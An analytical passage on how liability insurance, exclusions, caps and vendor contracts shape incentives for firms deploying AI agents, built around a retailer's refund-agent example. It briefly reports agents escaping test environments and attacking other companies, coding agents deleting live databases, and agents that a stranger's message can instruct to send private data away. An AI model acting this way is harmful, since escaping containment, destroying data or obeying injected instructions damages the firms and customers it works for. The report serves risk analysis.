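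Large firms may comply with a mandate by insuring themselves through a *captive*, a subsidiary whose only customer is its parent. Trout expects the largest AI developers to do this unless the law forbids it, and thinks much of the mandate's benefit would be lost, because a captive is unlikely to challenge its parent's optimism. A captive would weaken testing less at a large retailer, which already stands to lose the full $10 million. For the start-up, a captive would be useless unless somebody put $10 million into it, in which case it would work much like a minimum asset requirement.

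### Caps on liability

A statutory cap on liability can give a rich firm the incentives of a poor one. If the law capped any deployer's liability for an agent's fault at $2 million, testing would save the large retailer only $100,000 a year, so the retailer would stop testing. Running the untested agent would cost it $160,000 a year, and the sellers would bear $8 million of every $10 million loss.

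This is worse for deployment than full insurance at a flat premium that reflects the risk, because the retailer pays nothing for the protection. Sellers who accept a cap in a contract might negotiate lower fees in return, but they can't do that when a statute imposes the cap.

A cap also weakens any incentive a firm's insurer gives it to be safe. In the last row of the table, the start-up has bought $10 million of cover, but the cap limits the insurer's payout to $2 million. Skipping the tests therefore raises the start-up's premium by only $100,000, so it skips them.

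The main argument for caps is that insurers dislike covering potentially enormous losses. Trout expects a cap to lower premiums, and thinks a high cap would create little moral hazard because firms can't do much more to prevent accidents once the potential loss passes a certain size. In the example, the retailer would keep testing under any cap above $4 million. But a $5 million cap would cut the yearly cost of a tested agent from $500,000 to $350,000, so the retailer would still deploy some agents that did more harm than good.

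A liability cap is less dangerous if the law also requires the firm to insure up to that amount, since an insurer then has a financial reason to prevent accidents. The proposal Haykel discusses, immunity in exchange for outside audits, relies on an auditor instead. That could work if the audits were good, but an auditor doesn't automatically lose money when the agent fails.

Somebody still has to bear the losses above the cap. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that governments often have to step in when losses from catastrophes such as nuclear accidents exceed what private insurers will cover. A government is much less likely to compensate a few hundred online sellers whose balances have disappeared.

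## What AI cover looks like in 2026 and how deployers respond

Most of deployers' insurance predates AI agents. A retailer whose refund agent drained its sellers' balances would probably claim under a policy for cyberattacks, professional mistakes or general liability that neither mentions AI nor charges for it. Insurers call this *silent cover*. *Affirmative cover* names AI losses and charges for them, and an *exclusion* is a clause that removes AI losses from a policy.

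### Older policies that might pay

Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports an estimate by Trout and colleagues that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* adds that some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which published the estimate, does sell AI insurance. The figure is still plausible, because liability policies written for AI are so new. The start-up Armilla says in *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* that the first was its own, in April 2025.

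Insurers also seem to know little about what they are covering. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, quotes a finding by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re that general liability insurers don't model, underwrite or price AI risks. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, the organisers warned that the answers rested mostly on opinion, because insurers collect little data on how their customers use AI. A retailer that gives an agent control of its payments is therefore likely to pay the same premium as one that uses only clerks.

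In the earlier example, a retailer that could pass on 70% of its losses for free stopped testing its agent. Silent cover has that effect only if the retailer expects the insurer to pay. In *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, the insurer Chubb warns buyers that AI can make it harder to establish what caused a loss, especially when the claim depends on proving negligence or a defect.

Suppose the retailer thinks there is an even chance that its old policy would pay 70% of the $10 million loss. It then expects to bear 65% of the loss. Testing is worth $325,000 a year to it, more than the $200,000 it costs, so it keeps testing. But dropping the clerks who approve refunds would save $600,000 and add only $455,000 to its expected loss. Uncertain cover could therefore lead the retailer to let the agent act alone, even while it keeps testing.

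The managers who set up the agent may never have read the insurance policy. If so, the policy doesn't affect their decisions, and the insurer carries a risk it hasn't priced.

### Exclusions and new wording

Insurers can end the ambiguity by expressly covering AI or by excluding it, and the law firm Fenwick considers exclusion the more common choice. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The widest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the definition of generative AI is broad enough to include any machine-learning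 system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code.

Lyons gives the example of a factory's vision system that is slightly out of adjustment and passes an entire defective production run. That one error produces thousands of identical claims, and insurers have little history for estimating how often this will happen.

State regulators have mostly let insurers exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. They approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to do so, according to CSIS, which cites an April 2026 report in The Information. More than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. Insurers can choose not to use an approved exclusion, and AIG, which has the right to use one, says it has no current plans to do so. Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers* acknowledges that most AI exclusions are not yet in force. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer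 whom Jergler interviewed, expects insurers to start using them soon.

The ISO exclusions would make little difference to the retailer's refund agent, because general liability insurance isn't meant to cover a seller's lost revenue. A broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley would matter much more. It removes coverage under professional errors and directors' liability policies for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that an allegation of AI involvement would be enough for the insurer to refuse to pay.

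Cyber insurers have mostly responded differently. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, describes insurers reviewing their policy wording after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies. Those attacks caused no reported damage, but Xu and colleagues list cases from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents deleted companies' live databases with no hacker involved.

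Most cyber policies are written for cases where somebody broke in. If a company gives an agent access to its network to fix security holes, and the agent exploits one and exposes customers' data, it may be unclear whether the access was unauthorised. CSIS reports that security chiefs are being advised to check how their policies define a "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors might leave out an agent. According to Claims Journal, most cyber insurers are clarifying that they will pay when an agent causes an ordinary cyber incident. QBE, for example, treats AI as amplifying existing risks.

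Some executives are discussing two narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single model causes losses at many companies at once, and the other when an agent working as designed makes an expensive decision. Under the second, the insurer might pay if a criminal hijacked the refund agent, but not if the agent drained the sellers' balances through bad judgement. The retailer would then have more reason to test for bad judgement than for hijacking.

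An exclusion returns the full loss to the deployer, which should restore its reason to be careful, but only if it notices the change. A retailer that renews its policy without reading the new clause may keep taking risks as if it were insured. Exclusions also do little to make the start-up with $2 million in assets more careful, since it didn't test its agent when it was uninsured. For such a firm, an exclusion removes both the money that could have compensated the sellers and the insurer, the only party that might have insisted on tests.

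### What vendors promise

Vendors' standard contracts seem to cap damages at 12 months of fees. CSIS quotes that cap from OpenAI's business terms and reports that Anthropic and other model providers offer comparable terms. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re reports that these contracts typically contain no performance warranties. Even large deployers often accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are only a handful of leading model providers.

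OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google indemnify business customers against claims that a model's output infringed someone's intellectual property. CSIS lists injuries, discrimination, defamation, fraud and harm from an agent's autonomous actions among the harms these indemnities don't cover.

If the retailer also uses AI to write product descriptions, an indemnity with no conditions would leave it little financial reason to check whether the text was copied. That could still be sensible, because the vendor chose the training data and can filter the output for every customer at once. With the refund agent, however, the retailer decides how much the agent can pay out and who approves it, and under the usual contract it keeps nearly all of the resulting loss. So vendors' contracts generally give deployers more reason to be careful with agents, but give vendors less reason to make the agents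 reliable.

Smaller vendors may offer more generous contracts, but they may be unable to pay what they promise. Armilla notes that insurance for technology companies often excludes liability a company takes on by contract, so a vendor that promises to reimburse the retailer for a $10 million loss may have to pay it from its own funds.

### Laws that could move the loss

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Its effect on deployers would depend on whether victims could still sue them. If a seller could recover only from the developer, the retailer deploying the agent would get free protection and could raise the agent's payment limit at the developer's expense. If the retailer stayed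 liable, it would still have a reason to test, and the developer would gain one too.

CSIS recommends a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on the programmes for nuclear accidents and terrorism. It also suggests a scheme like the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits lawsuits against sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology. Such protection would encourage deployment. Its effect on safety would depend on how strict the approval process was and whether there was a charge for the backstop.

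Europe has added less liability than it once planned. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The EU did extend its product liability rules to software and AI, but the law professor Andrea Bertolini, cited by CSIS, thinks the reform keeps the limitations that made the old rules ineffective. In Britain, people harmed by an AI system usually have to prove negligence, because the law mostly doesn't treat AI as a product.

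China is using insurance to speed up AI adoption. In March 2026, four government bodies issued guidelines that made AI a priority for specialised insurance, with dedicated reserves to support it. If those reserves keep premiums below expected losses, Chinese deployers will have the same incentive to take risks as American banks that paid a flat rate for deposit insurance.

### Policies written for AI

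Two attempts to map AI insurance give very different impressions of how much is covered. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, published a table adapted from work by the broker Aon that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded, 9 have limited cover and 13 have cover available. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found a public position in 461 combinations, of which 53% were affirmative cover, 28% were silent and 20% were exclusions.

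The studies counted different things. The Geneva Association's table covers traditional policy types, many of which would never have paid for the loss anyway. Leung and colleagues included 14 specialist products and counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it. They describe their result as an upper limit, since the contract may cover less than the marketing suggests.

A company that deploys an agent bought from someone else has fewer options than these counts suggest. AXA XL's generative AI endorsement, for example, covers only companies that develop or deploy their own model, not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that insurers can check a company's own model more easily than one it bought and can't inspect.

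#### Armilla's liability policy

Armilla's policy is close to what the retailer needs. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* advertises cover for agents' wrong decisions, their failures to pass cases to a human, false statements, and fines over AI that underperforms. In one of its examples, customers bring a class action against a retailer whose chatbot promised refunds that the retailer doesn't offer, and the policy pays the settlement and agreed legal costs above a deductible. The policy pays up to $5 million per model and $25 million in total.

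The limit per model could matter more for incentives than the deductible. If the refund agent causes a $10 million loss, the retailer bears at least $5 million because of the limit. Testing is then worth $250,000 a year to the retailer, so it keeps testing even if the premium is flat. It would still drop the clerks, because that adds only $350,000 to its expected loss and saves $600,000. The limit also doesn't discourage carelessness about smaller losses, which the policy would cover in full above the deductible.

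Armilla bases its prices on a technical review of each system. Its founder says in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (Thaler, 2025) that the company can estimate the probability that a model will fail without years of claims data. Such an estimate would let an insurer charge less for better-tested systems. Armilla's product page mentions no monitoring after the sale and no duty to report a new model or wider permissions. This is weak evidence that its policies lack these terms, since full policy wordings often include them. Without them, a retailer could pass the review with a $100 payment limit and raise it to $10,000 the next week.

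In another of Armilla's examples, a purchasing agent falls below the accuracy target in its insurance policy and orders from the wrong suppliers, and the policy covers the clients' claims. Munich Re's aiSure uses a similar trigger, so the customer pays for errors within the agreed rate. An accuracy trigger works well for frequent mistakes but poorly for rare disasters, because an agent that handles 999,999 refunds correctly and then empties every seller's account would still have an excellent accuracy score.

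#### AIUC's audited cover

AIUC ties its insurance to a standard for agents called AIUC-1. The company says that safer systems get better terms, and that both the price and availability of cover depend on audit results (Insurance Journal, *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI*, 2025). CSIS puts the coverage limit at $50 million per customer.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, AIUC helps a company fix gaps in its policies and technical controls, then attacks the system to see whether it can make the agent leak data, follow hidden instructions or misuse its tools. An audit follows. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a consultancy's listing for certification help, auditors repeat the review every year and the technical tests at least every quarter.

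Quarterly testing is a large improvement on an annual questionnaire, but the software can change between tests. Suppose the retailer's vendor replaces the underlying model the day after a test, and the change raises the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 3% to 8%. Over the three months before the next test, this adds $125,000 to the expected loss. Requiring a retest after every change of model would close this gap.

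The audit also has to cover the agent as the insured company uses it. AIUC insures vendors as well as their customers, and a vendor's certificate applies to the agent as the vendor set it up. The insurer learns little from it about a retailer that connects the agent to its payment system, removes the payment limit and no longer has clerks on duty.

AIUC's Kvist told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not carmakers, run crash tests, and that AI agents need the same. AIUC is independent of the companies whose agents it tests, but it has its own commercial interest, since it both issues the standard (Mindgard, *AIUC-1 Explained*) and sells the insurance. That could make the standard more demanding, because an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to prevent them. But Leung and colleagues classify AIUC and Armilla as managing general agents, firms that design and sell policies while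 other insurers carry the risk. Such a firm typically earns commission on sales. It still needs to keep losses low if it wants those insurers to renew, but losses affect it later and less directly than they affect the insurers.

#### A performance warranty

The third product protects a company that buys AI software. Armilla AI's sample *AI Software Performance Warranty* (2024) has no deductible and lasts a year. If the software misses the accuracy and fairness targets in Armilla's assessment, the buyer can claim up to the annual cost of the model after giving the vendor time to fix it.

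The warranty's limit is so low that full cover with no deductible gives the retailer little reason to be careless. If the retailer pays $48,000 a year for its agent, the warranty covers less than 0.5% of a $10 million loss. It protects the retailer against having bought bad software, but leaves the retailer with almost all of the harm that the software causes.

#### Small firms and unpriced settings

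Insurers have begun to offer affirmative cover to smaller deployers. HSB, part of Munich Re, started selling AI liability insurance to small businesses in March 2026. The cyber insurer Cowbell followed in November with a policy specifically for agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). A new company, Harbor, has also entered the field (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*). These policies could reach firms like the judgment-proof start-up, though insurers would probably have to automate their checks.

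Leung and colleagues found a more specific gap in pricing. No product in their study appeared to directly price the combination of access to private data, exposure to material from strangers and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Security researchers consider an agent with all three especially dangerous, because a stranger's message could instruct it to send the data away. A refund agent that reads customers' emails and order histories and writes back to them has all three. A retailer that removed one would make its agent much harder to exploit, but might get no discount for it.

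### Pricing an agent by what it does

In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) proposes that insurers base prices mainly on autonomy. Zhu's scale starts with assistants that only draft text, followed by tools that need human approval, agents that act alone, groups of agents, and systems that control machinery. An insurer would ask which systems an agent can change and what approvals it needs, and could check the answers against the retailer's records.

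Xu and colleagues go further and price each run of an agent from its log. Their method scores every action on five features:

- whether anyone can reverse it
- how much it could affect
- how uncertain its result is
- how late in the run it comes
- how clearly a loss could be traced to the agent.

Reversibility counts most, because the score for an action that only reads data is close to zero however the other features look. The method then combines the scores with what the customer has at stake. The insurer's expected claim for a run is

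p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a loss, v reflects how clearly the agent caused it, and ρ is the share the customer keeps. S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible, C is the policy limit, and E is the average over possible losses. Suppose a run of the refund agent has a 2% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, v is 0.9, the customer keeps 30%, the deductible is $10,000 and the limit is $1 million. The expected claim is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.7 × $40,000, or $504. A run that only looked up an order would cost almost nothing to insure.

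In 25,000 simulated runs, this method's price differed from the assumed expected loss by an average of $569, compared with $17,700 for a price based only on the product. The comparison favors the method because the researchers used the same kind of rules to calculate the losses and to set the prices. An expert audit left 295 of 300 loss estimates unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

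A better test used 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents. The score ranked a bad run as riskier than a good one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network reached 68%. The score is only modestly better than chance, but Xu and colleagues prefer it to the network because a customer could examine and dispute it.

Xu and colleagues found that accurate prices alone did not reduce the worst losses. Those losses fell, by an estimated 72% on 1,000 real runs, only when the system also stopped risky actions for review. The study could not test whether risk-based premiums change behaviour, because the runs had already happened and no customer could respond to the price by testing more or lowering a payment limit.

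In the simulations, premiums that covered only average losses left the insurer short of money, even when it had full logs. Adding a large surcharge for the worst outcomes allowed premiums to cover claims and costs in about 80% of cases, but fewer customers bought cover. The method also suits only agents with a fixed job and limited permissions, such as a refund agent. It would not work for a general-purpose assistant, because the insurer would have no comparable runs to learn from.

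### What each arrangement should do to the retailer

The table applies the earlier figures to the available arrangements. It treats testing and the clerks as separate decisions, as before, and ignores deductibles.

| Arrangement | Does the retailer test? | Does it keep the clerks? | Retailer's share of a $10m loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent cover for 70%, which the retailer is sure of | No | No | $3m |
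| The same cover, with an even chance that it pays | Yes | No | $3m or $10m |
| Exclusion that the retailer knows about | Yes | Yes | $10m |
| Exclusion that the retailer has missed, on a policy it thinks pays 70% | No | No | $10m |
| $5m limit per model, flat premium | Yes | No | $5m |
| 70% cover, with a premium that depends on testing only | Yes | No | $3m |
| 70% cover, with a premium that depends on testing and approvals | Yes | Yes | $3m |
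| Warranty worth one year's fees of $48,000 | Yes | Yes | About $9.95m |

As before, the retailer drops human approval more readily than testing. It keeps approval only when it knows that it bears nearly the whole loss or when its premium depends on approval. If real deployers face similar costs, moral hazard would first appear as more autonomous agents, and an insurer that audited only the quality of the agent would miss it.

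The table also leaves out how many agents the retailer deploys. That number should rise most when the retailer is sure it has silent cover, and should fall when it knows about an exclusion.

### Evidence about deployers themselves

No published study appears to have measured whether insurance, an indemnity or an exclusion changed how many agents firms deployed, how much autonomy they gave them or how well they tested them. The available evidence consists of surveys, statements by people who sell insurance, and predictions.

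The best evidence is on deployment. It includes the 60% of business leaders who said that worries about errors had slowed their use of AI, and a Geneva Association survey, cited by CSIS, of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than two thirds of those buyers said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for explicit generative AI cover. They might not pay that much in practice, but their answers suggest that they see uninsured AI losses as a real cost.

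Insurers agree. AIUC told Insurance Journal that its insurance makes it easier for enterprises to adopt AI. On Armilla's product page, the chief executive of Private AI, a software vendor, credits an Armilla warranty with helping to speed up talks with large customers. Armilla also reports that large companies have begun to demand AI insurance from their suppliers in writing. These are sales claims, but a vendor's testimonial is reasonable evidence that cover can help close a deal. It also raises the possibility that some customers accept the warranty and ask fewer questions of their own.

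CSIS warns that adoption will slow as AI exclusions spread, and in the worst case could come to "a screeching halt". Its main analogy is the 2012 sanctions that cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, after which Iran's exports plunged. But nearly all major oil ports require tankers to be insured, whereas a retailer can usually run an agent without any cover, so the analogy fits best where a customer or lender requires insurance. The exclusions are also too recent to show whether the prediction is right.

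Both the insurers and CSIS support the claim that cover leads firms to deploy more AI, but neither measures safety. CSIS quotes Aon's Kevin Kalinich, who told a Senate subcommittee that adoption is stronger and faster where AI governance is robust. That could be because good governance makes managers confident, or because well-run companies adopt new technology sooner. Neither explanation would show that insurance had improved the governance.

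The most revealing evidence about autonomy may be what supporters of AI insurance hope it will do. Xu and colleagues argue that organisations keep people in the loop partly so that someone is accountable for an expensive mistake, and that this makes automation less worthwhile. They want insurance to take over that role, with people reviewing only selected runs. The remaining review could be better targeted if insurers price the runs well, but otherwise the insurance would remove a safeguard without replacing it.

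There are only predictions about how cover affects testing. For example, the memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* predicts that insured AI companies will evaluate their systems less thoroughly, release them faster, give them more autonomy and use them in riskier settings. After an incident, an insured company may also spend longer watching the problem and managing its image before it fixes or withdraws the system, because it bears less of the cost of delay. The memo is mainly about developers, and it argues that insurers can reduce these effects. It gives reasons for its predictions but no data on AI companies.

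Researchers could soon get better evidence, because companies renew their policies in different months and insurers are adopting exclusions at different times in different states. Texas operators came under the bond requirement in a similarly staggered way, as each renewed its licence. A study could compare deployers that had just lost silent cover with similar ones whose policies had not yet come up for renewal. Researchers would need data on how many agents each firm ran, what those agents could do without approval and how often the firm tested them. Insurers that read agents' logs could supply most of that data.
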